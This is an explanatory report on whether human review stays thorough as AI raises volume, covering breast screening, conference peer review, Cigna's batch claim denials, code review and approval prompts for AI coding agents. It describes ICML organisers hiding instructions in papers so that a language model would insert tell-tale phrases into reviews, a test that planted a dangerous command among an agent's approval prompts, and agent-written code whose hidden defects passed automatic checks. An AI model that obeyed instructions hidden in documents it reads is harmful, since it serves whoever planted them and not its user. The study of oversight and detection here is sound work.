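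A missed cancer harms the woman most, but the screening programme learns about it too. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is a key quality indicator for screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. The rate is an imperfect measure because some tumours grow quickly between screenings or don't show up in dense tissue, so an interval cancer isn't always a radiologist's error. Still, a programme that cut back too far on reading mammograms would eventually see the rate rise.

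### Scientific papers

AI can increase the number of scientific papers that need review. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do, and submissions have risen sharply. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and CHI, which covers how people use computers. The other figures below come from *Explaining the New Policies*, by the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), and from the STOC list of submissions.

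| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| CHI | 3,182 (2023) | 6,730 (2026) |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 20,000 (2026) | 60,000 (2027) |
| STOC | about 800 (2026) | 1,665 (2027) |

AI isn't the only cause. ICLR's organisers point out that machine learning was growing quickly before AI could write a passable paper. They add that AI can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them.

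The number of reviewers can grow too, so papers aren't necessarily getting fewer reviews. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's, while its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members. The committee went from roughly two members for every three papers to almost one per paper. At ICML 2026, where qualified authors had to review other people's papers, the main track produced 90,822 reviews, just under four per paper and about five per reviewer.

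Papers may be getting less expert reviewers. Early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, almost always unpaid, and ICLR's organisers warn that those at the very start of their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design. The number of people with ten years' experience can't grow as fast as a reviewing committee, which can triple in a year.

Some authors don't seem to have read their own papers closely. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 that contained blanks or instructions to replace made-up results with real ones. One paper labelled the values in its tables as "simulated placeholder results". Shah cautions that this doesn't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. Twenty is a tiny fraction of 60,000 submissions, though it includes only cases where the problem was visible in the text.

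### STOC's new rules

STOC's committee is worried about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the problem or the solution. For 2027 it limited each author to five submissions, put authors' names on the papers and made all submissions public. Authors must also submit a video of at least one of them explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, and the committee expects them to disclose how.

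The video rule takes up authors' time but not necessarily reviewers' time. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. The rule might restore some of the deterrent to submitting weak work that AI removes in Achim's model of a journal, because explaining a proof on camera is fairly easy only for someone who understands it.

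Even with the rules, the committee received 1,665 submissions. It had thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable expectation, and perhaps many more without new policies. The total is about 17 for each of its 99 members, though outside reviewers share the work. Nobody can tell how many papers would have arrived without the rules, and authors won't hear the decisions until February 2027.

ICLR set looser limits for 2027. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, but fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that the year before, so the rule could hardly reduce the total. Authors may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. Such papers take up reviewers' time without adding a reviewer, and they made up about 20% of submissions in 2026, or nearly 4,000. Submissions for 2027 still tripled from the year before.

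### Who writes the reviews?

Reviewers have also turned to AI, though researchers disagree about how much of the writing it does. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. One classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and the other 5%. Their estimates of the share written without AI were closer, at 44% and 34%. The difference is mostly in reviews that a person may have drafted and AI polished, or that AI may have drafted and a person polished.

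Authors seldom object publicly to AI-written reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a search of 159,775 comments by ICLR 2026 authors, which found only 58 cases of an author accusing a particular reviewer of using AI to write a review. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed 50 of those 58 reviews as fully AI-generated. If even 5% of the conference's reviews were AI-generated, most of the affected authors either didn't notice or didn't complain.

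Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on reviewers' use of language models at ICML 2026. Some reviewers weren't allowed to use them. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among randomly assigned reviewers, the AI-text detector Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser rule. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model anyway. Those who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload.

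The organisers caught far fewer. They hid instructions in the papers that would make a language model insert particular phrases into a review, and this flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. This is a rare case of reviewers being penalised for careless reviews, but the penalty was for using AI, so it did not apply to someone who skimmed a paper and wrote a vague review by hand.

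The choice of rule had almost no effect on papers' scores or on which papers the conference accepted. This is limited evidence that AI makes no difference, because many reviewers in both groups used it, and the share of human-written reviews differed by only 13 percentage points. Even if AI raised the score of each affected review by half a point on the six-point scale, the two groups' average scores would differ by only about 0.06 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error. Scores also don't measure how carefully reviewers read the papers.

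Of the reviewers who used language models, 76.3% said they saved time, and about as many said their reviews got better. Most said they checked the output carefully. These are self-reports, and the survey left out anyone the organisers had caught. The survey doesn't show whether reviewers spent the saved time on the paper or on something else. The scientists in a separate survey by Codreanu and colleagues put most of their saved time back into research, which would produce more papers to review.

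### How much do reviewers miss?

An interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings, can reveal that a radiologist missed something, but peer review has no equivalent. A false result may mislead other researchers for years before anyone finds out, and nobody traces it back to the people who approved the paper. Reviewers were already missing errors before the latest surge in submissions. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper, and it was identified in only one of 79 human reviews.

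Because the quality of reviews is so low to begin with, AI might improve them even if people put less effort into them. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI wrote better reviews than well-paid experts by every measure they could construct. Other comparisons they cite had mixed results. For 119 articles at the journal BMJ Open, people raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI's reviews on five of seven criteria. AAAI kept its human reviews and added one labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers.

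Better reviews can still mislead the editor. If a reviewer pastes in an AI critique without reading it, the author may get useful comments, but the editor may wrongly believe that an expert has examined the paper.

### Cigna's claim reviews

The insurance case is older and involves simpler software. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, March 2023) described a system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. An algorithm called PXDX flagged claims for tests or treatments that the company didn't consider acceptable for the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

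Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica obtained. That comes to about 100 hours of review. Even five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of around 70 full-time doctors over the two months. A former company doctor described the routine as "click and submit", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

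One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, according to Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. At five minutes each, reviewing those claims would have taken 5,000 hours. A month has about 730, so the director cannot have read all the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that its process didn't break state laws. A mismatch between two codes may need little medical judgement, and a computer can spot one reliably. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and expect that doctor to look at the patient's records. If the decision needed no judgement, the doctor's signature only made it look as if Cigna had met the rule.

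A wrongly denied claim left the patient with an unexpected bill, and former employees told Rucker and colleagues that Cigna knew many people would pay it rather than appeal. When patients paid, the insurer kept the money and never learned of the error. Because a wrongful denial that nobody appeals costs the insurer nothing, no error rate in Lijo's model of checking is high enough to justify reading the file.

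### What has happened since the Cigna report

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge let parts of the case proceed, including claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members, given that Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough supporting facts, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports, but they were free to try again.

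In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Cigna denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". More than three years after the earlier report, no court has decided whether they are right. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, the parties agreed to drop a third named plaintiff, leaving two. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, the two sides asked for more time to gather evidence. They had not yet argued over whether the case could cover other patients.

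Lawmakers have concentrated on newer AI. A US Senate committee found that AI claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays, and several state legislatures took up bills on how insurers use it, according to NFP, an insurance broker. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Such laws stop software from issuing a denial alone. But doctors already signed Cigna's denials, so these laws change little unless someone also checks whether the doctor opened the file.

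### Does volume matter more than who sees the mistakes?

Review may stay thorough where outsiders fix the number of items and someone measures what reviewers miss, but become less thorough where the number can grow freely and misses are hard to see.

| | Breast screening | Peer review | Cigna's PXDX system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the number of items | Age limits for screening | Authors' decisions to submit | Patients' claims and the insurer's rules |
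| Human attention per item | One or two readings | Just under four reviews at ICML | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Who bears the cost of a miss | The patient | Readers, and authors of good papers | The patient |
| Who counts the misses | The screening programme | Almost nobody | Nobody, unless the patient appeals |

Cigna's system doesn't fit the first half of this guess. The software flagged claims but didn't create the need for medical care, so the number of claims depended largely on factors outside the company. Review was still about as cursory as it could be. A limit on volume evidently doesn't protect review when the organisation gains from skipping it and nobody counts the errors.

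Peer review fits the guess only loosely. Submissions have grown and reviewers say they feel overwhelmed, but conferences have recruited many more reviewers, and nobody has shown that they spend less time on each paper. The planted flaw suggests that reviews may not have been very thorough to begin with.

Screening comes closest to review that "keeps its depth", although that description isn't quite right because human reading fell by nearly half. Detection held up because the researchers chose which readings to drop and then measured the result. MASAI was also a trial designed to count missed cancers. A clinic that adopts the same system without tracking its interval cancers could gradually become less thorough without noticing.

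These three cases can't separate the effect of counting misses from the effect of who profits from them, because screening does well on both and Cigna did badly on both. The software company that He and colleagues studied offers a partial comparison. Human review declined there even though managers could see when developers undid a change, and the share of changes undone didn't rise. Counting mistakes may therefore help an organisation see which parts of human review it can safely give up more than it helps preserve that review.

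## Does more time make a reviewer more careful?

More time for review helps only if reviewers catch more mistakes with it. Radiologists and programmers tend to miss more when they hurry. But people with enough time still approve faulty work, particularly when faults are rare, when a machine has already suggested an answer, or when they don't know what to look for.

### Radiologists who read faster

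In a 2015 pilot study, five radiologists each reported on 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses on 6 of the 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of the 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. The sample is so small that the true increase in the rate of major misses could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points.

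In an earlier experiment, nearly all of 14 radiologists coped with reporting in half their usual time, and they even raised fewer false alarms. But they said they couldn't have kept up that pace. Muroff and Berlin, who reviewed research of this kind, objected that it often generalises from a few radiologists reading a few images, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

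The effect of speed is harder to see in everyday work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of 27 CT reports that contained a discrepancy with 27 that didn't. The reports with a discrepancy had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and the others 25.0. Reporting times varied so widely that a difference of several minutes could have gone undetected. Difficult scans also take longer and lead to more errors, which could hide any benefit from taking more time.

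*Computed tomographic colonography* used a larger sample, 4,862 bowel scans. Radiologists took about half an hour on average to read a scan they judged normal. Those who took 16% longer, or roughly five minutes, detected polyps at a rate only about 1% higher. Slower radiologists may differ from faster ones in other ways, but the result suggests that adding five minutes to an unhurried reading helps much less than restoring lost time to a rushed one.

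### How fast can people check code?

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had followed a method for recording and reviewing their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, which would seem very slow to most programmers today, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code but still missed many.

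*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects older measurements, including a set from 1991 that covers a wide range of speeds. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines | Hours to read 1,000 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 1.3 | 6.0 |

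Inspectors found about the same number of errors per hour at every speed. A manager who counted the errors each reviewer found would therefore see nothing wrong with reading five times as fast, even though the faster reviewers missed 29 errors per 1,000 lines that slower reviewers would have caught. The table may exaggerate the effect of speed, because inspectors may have read simple code faster, and simple code has fewer errors.

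At the company that set out to double its output, the median change had grown to 61 lines by April 2026. Reading 61 lines at 200 lines an hour takes 18 minutes. A reviewer with only ten minutes would have to read 366 lines an hour.

Research on security bugs also suggests that workload matters. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the defect, though the time to complete a review can include waiting as well as reading. Developers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch it, which the researchers interpret as a sign of fatigue. Developers who often reviewed each other's code caught more defects.

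Adding reviewers may do less than giving a good reviewer more time. Slides from the University of Maryland (2010) describe an experiment on 88 code inspections over 18 months at the telecoms company Lucent. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to a team and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither choice significantly affected how many defects the inspections found, though some combinations took much longer. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) summarises earlier research, which found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they would find.

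### When the machine answers first

People who review AI's work usually see its answer before forming their own. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when checking it would have shown that it was wrong.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested this with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

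| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The experts were more accurate with AI and a countdown than alone without a countdown. But AI also led them into new mistakes. A genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert correctly judged alone whether an image met that threshold, then switched to the wrong answer after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, about 7%. AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong answers.

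The countdown didn't make these switches more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. It did seem to make them worse, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. These are very few cases, and a countdown on each image is unlike the pressure of a growing pile of work. Rosbach and colleagues also note that people relied more on automation under time pressure in some earlier experiments and less in others.

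*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis, found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence was stronger under the countdown and weaker among more experienced experts. If these results apply elsewhere, giving reviewers more time would make them rely on AI somewhat less, but they would still sometimes abandon a correct judgement.

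### When almost every item is fine

Suppose a careful reviewer receives 1,000 items, 10 of which are faulty, and catches six of the faulty ones. With no false alarms, the reviewer will make the right decision 99.6% of the time. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. The reviewer may find it hard to stay alert when close reading makes so little difference to the result on most days.

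People also tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. With these included, about 1% of all cases had cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected to find them.

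The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, and the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a test. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been at least as motivated when they believed the patients were real. Experiments on other visual searches show the same pattern. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%, people missed them four times as often.

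Better AI may therefore reduce missed faults by a smaller factor than it reduces faults overall. Suppose an improvement cuts the number of faulty items tenfold, from 100 per 1,000 to 10, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 12% to 30%. The number of missed faults still falls, from 12 to 3, but only fourfold.

Slowing people down doesn't seem to help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tried seven ways of improving people's performance, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also caused more false alarms.

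*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was easy. Evidence on fatigue is also mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* reports on five sets of readings. Performance declined most when radiologists read 100 chest CT scans with limited time for each, and there was no such decline in shorter sets of 27 to 50 mammograms. Reviewing a document or a code change involves more reasoning than searching an image, so the effect could be much larger or smaller there.

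### Approving what an AI agent does

Approval prompts for AI agents appear constantly and rarely involve a fault. A coding agent such as Claude Code can be set to ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that users are approving commands without reading them. If only one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of all commands. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, researchers had to plant a command that nobody should approve.

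Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly might account for some of this decline, since they get through more prompts.

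An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers can leave an agent running longer if it doesn't stop to ask. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command couldn't have damaged anything they cared about. Developers may look more closely at commands that affect their own files. Still, a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips the prompts, so many developers have stopped looking at all.

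Auto mode became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic reports that at companies that have adopted it, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. The most productive users may have been the most likely to adopt it, but if auto mode caused even part of the difference, people are using some of the time they no longer spend on prompts to produce more code for someone else to review.

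### Rubber-stamping or supervising by exception?

Experienced users don't simply stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

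Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The new strategy is a sensible use of limited attention, because people catch few dangerous commands when they approve them one at a time.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence that users catch serious mistakes. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad one without interrupting, so people who turn off approvals would interrupt more even if they watched no more closely. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user wanted to take over. None of these figures measures how many harmful actions users failed to notice.

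People also seem to be less involved in complex tasks. In a sample of software connected to Claude, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, but there are probably also more chances for unexpected errors.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. Its own experiment supports that argument, although Anthropic would benefit if regulators agreed. But people who step in only when something goes wrong need some sign that it has. They can easily notice a crash or a blocked command, but may miss a program that runs smoothly and gives the wrong answer.

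### Faults that give no warning

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people handled such faults while using a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. In one of these, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the problem, because the total should have been zero.

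Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the required automatic test, but in 23 of those the checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, their test revealed the defect, but they didn't realise what the result meant.

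Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the longer time went to correcting the defect and testing the correction after finding it, so the difference may overstate how much extra time helps. The study can't show how many of the missed defects participants would have found if they had been told to spend another five minutes.

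More skilled programmers seemed to fix more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People who hand most of their programming to AI may therefore learn to use it well without getting better at catching its mistakes. They may even get worse. One person interviewed for the study felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but the experiment was too short to measure a loss of skill.

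Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people respond to errors they can see. In its experiment with 577 people, those who saw an AI make more mistakes used it less. As AI makes fewer visible mistakes, people will probably check it less, which is reasonable only if hidden mistakes become rarer too.

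### Can AI help people check AI?

AI explanations can save reviewers time while making them worse at finding errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants got the full article, some got the three most relevant paragraphs, and others got an AI-written explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors.

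Irons and colleagues asked the AI to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, which put the explanations at a disadvantage. An AI asked to look for mistakes might have been more useful. But many products explain why an answer is right, so the experiment is a fair test of a common design. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may still do better with the whole article when answers are complicated.

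Seeing an AI's answers can also help mainly when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people its two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, this imbalance disappeared, but they did about 25 percentage points worse on the questions the AI had got right and no better on the others. Hiding the AI's answers therefore reduced misplaced trust without helping people catch more of its errors.

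Whether making reviewers stop and think helps appears to depend on what they are asked to think about. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested questions designed to make people think before accepting an AI's plan for a writing task. People were best at judging whether the work contained errors when the questions asked them to examine the plan's assumptions. With "what if" questions, they were slightly less accurate on average than people who had no questions.

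*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that helps explain these differences. The research found that explanations stop people from blindly accepting bad advice only when they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. A relevant paragraph from the source makes checking easier because the reader can compare it with the answer, while a fluent argument for the answer gives the reader another claim to check.

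### When an extra minute is worth most

Adding one minute to each of the 1,000 reviews in the earlier example would take almost 17 hours. If that raised the share of the ten faults caught from 60% to 70%, the reviewer would find one more fault. Suppose instead that 100 of the items carry some warning sign and contain eight of the ten faults. Spending ten extra minutes on each of those would take the same 17 hours. If the reviewer then caught 90% of their faults instead of 60%, they would find 2.4 more on average. The numbers are invented, but concentrating on risky items would still find more faults under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

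How much time reviewers can give each item depends partly on how well the AI system flags its doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, presumably because the second system was better at flagging doubtful outputs. With the second system, the same reviewers working the same hours could spend about a third more time on each item they reviewed.

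A warning sign also creates the risk that reviewers may stop looking for faults in anything it doesn't flag. In the example, two of the ten faults are among the 900 unflagged items. Reviewers would also need to check some of those items closely, if only to find out whether the warning sign still works.

Extra time helps most when a reviewer is rushing, knows the subject and is checking something likely to contain a serious fault that automated tests would miss. It helps much less when someone is answering their eightieth approval prompt of the day, or when a radiologist has already studied a scan for half an hour. A programmer who saves an hour with AI would probably catch more bugs by spending it on three risky changes than by adding a minute to each of sixty changes.

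## What can keep review time from being absorbed?

Each item gets more review if fewer items arrive or if reviewers spend more hours on them. A team can also reduce the review each item needs. Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures they had used or seen used and which two had helped most, and about 640 answered. These are eight of the 14 measures.

| Measure | What it changes | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
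|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | Review needed | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what they intended | Review needed | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | Review needed | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | Reviewer hours | 27% | 16% |
| Authors wait until a change is ready, for example until it passes the build | Review needed | 41% | 15% |
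| The system blocks very large or complex changes | Size of items | 18% | 11% |
| The organisation assigns more people or hours | Reviewer hours | 31% | 11% |
| Reviewers get training or sessions to share knowledge | Review needed | 12% | 10% |

People chose from the measures they had come across, so the last column favours common ones. Dividing it by the previous column gives a different order, with training first. Over four fifths of the people who had come across training chose it, compared with about two thirds for self-review and only about a third for more people or hours. This calculation is also biased, because someone who has come across only two measures can only choose those two. Newman and colleagues point out that a measure people find helpful hasn't necessarily been shown to work.

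None of the 14 measures directly limits how many changes people submit. A company can't easily refuse its own employees' work, but an open-source project can turn strangers away.

### Fewer items

Treude and Baltes looked for alternatives to pull requests in 50 documents by companies, project maintainers and programmers, published between October 2025 and October 2026. The response they found most often in actual use was restricting who may submit code.

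The Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. The Ladybird browser project accepts code only from its maintainers. The Rust language project accepts AI-generated changes only if contributors disclose the use of AI, arrange the change in advance, test it well and avoid critical code. Its reviewers may close anything else "no questions asked". GitHub now lets projects cap the number of open pull requests from people without permission to change the code themselves.

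A cap on open pull requests limits how many are waiting for review more than how many are submitted over time. Contributors who have reached the limit can submit another change as soon as a reviewer deals with an earlier one, so a faster reviewer gets more to review. But the cap keeps the queue from growing indefinitely, which may relieve some of the pressure to hurry.

Ghostty's reason for its policy resembles Achim's argument about journals. The effort of writing a change used to discourage careless contributions, and AI agents removed that obstacle.

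It is unknown whether restrictions improve reviews. Of the 44 documents that took a position on pull requests, 15 offered only arguments and eight offered anecdotes. Some of the others included measurements, but none tested whether any proposed policy improves review. Rust counted 1,281 open pull requests, which shows how large its backlog was but not whether the policy reduced it. Limits can also be too loose to hold volume down. At STOC, submissions roughly doubled despite a cap of five per author.

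Restricting who can submit changes places much of the burden on newcomers. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits (recorded changes to the code). A project with those figures that shut out casual contributors would lose about half its contributors but almost none of its accepted changes. It might still save reviewers a lot of time, because they also review changes that end up rejected, which the figures leave out and AI has probably made more common.

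Restrictions could also reduce the number of reviewers later. Treude and Baltes cite research in which project owners judged newcomers by their visible activity before giving them the right to change the code. A project that turns newcomers away may have trouble replacing maintainers who leave.

### More hours

Companies have to find the hours for review among their own staff. Newman and colleagues recommend that companies mention reviewing in performance evaluations, where it now competes with output targets; one interviewee spoke of needing "to merge 3 PRs a week". The survey doesn't show whether rewarding review makes it more careful, and rewarding the number of reviews could encourage people to approve changes quickly.

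In the survey, reviewers also reported how they managed their own attention. Spending more time on review and being selective about what to examine within a change tied as the most helpful approaches, but the results are too imprecise to show which helps more.

Few employers have dedicated reviewers whose workload the law limits. Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer do.

### A legal limit on workload

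Cytotechnologists examine Pap smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. According to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the Wall Street Journal reported in 1987 on "Pap mills" that gave them an incentive to rush, and a 1988 US law led to a limit of 100 slides a day. The limit is proportional to hours worked, so someone who screens for four hours may read at most 50. Each slide therefore gets an average of at least 4.8 minutes over an eight-hour day, however many are waiting.

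The regulation, which ASCT (2012) quotes, calls 100 slides "an absolute maximum" and forbids laboratories to use it as a performance target. Supervisors must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on performance, and reassess it at least every six months. One laboratory inspector told Paxton that, in practice, 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had the maximum as their personal limit. A laboratory that breaks the limit must rescreen all of that person's slides from that day, but the inspector had never known a laboratory to discover a violation on its own.

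In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine that picks out 22 areas of each slide. If a cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal in them, nobody has to examine the rest. The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with the machine, which halved the minimum average time per slide to 144 seconds. Elsheikh (2012), who chaired a professional task force on these workloads, calculated that handling a slide and using the computer took 91 of those seconds. That left 53 seconds for the 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds each.

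The higher limit let laboratories use the time the machine saved to read more slides. It also relied on speeds that nobody had kept up for a full day. The fastest reader in the manufacturer's trial worked at a rate equivalent to 230 slides a day, but for only a little over four hours a day.

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens when people using the machine speed up. Three cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, they aimed to be 15% faster still. Their colleagues screened every slide again.

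Between the first and last periods, the cytotechnologists' average rose from 88 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. They examined fewer slides in full, and the share they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The rate of missed abnormalities rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, though this could be due to chance. Two of the three cytotechnologists used a timer to keep up their pace. They said afterwards that they had thought less about the patients and felt guilty about it.

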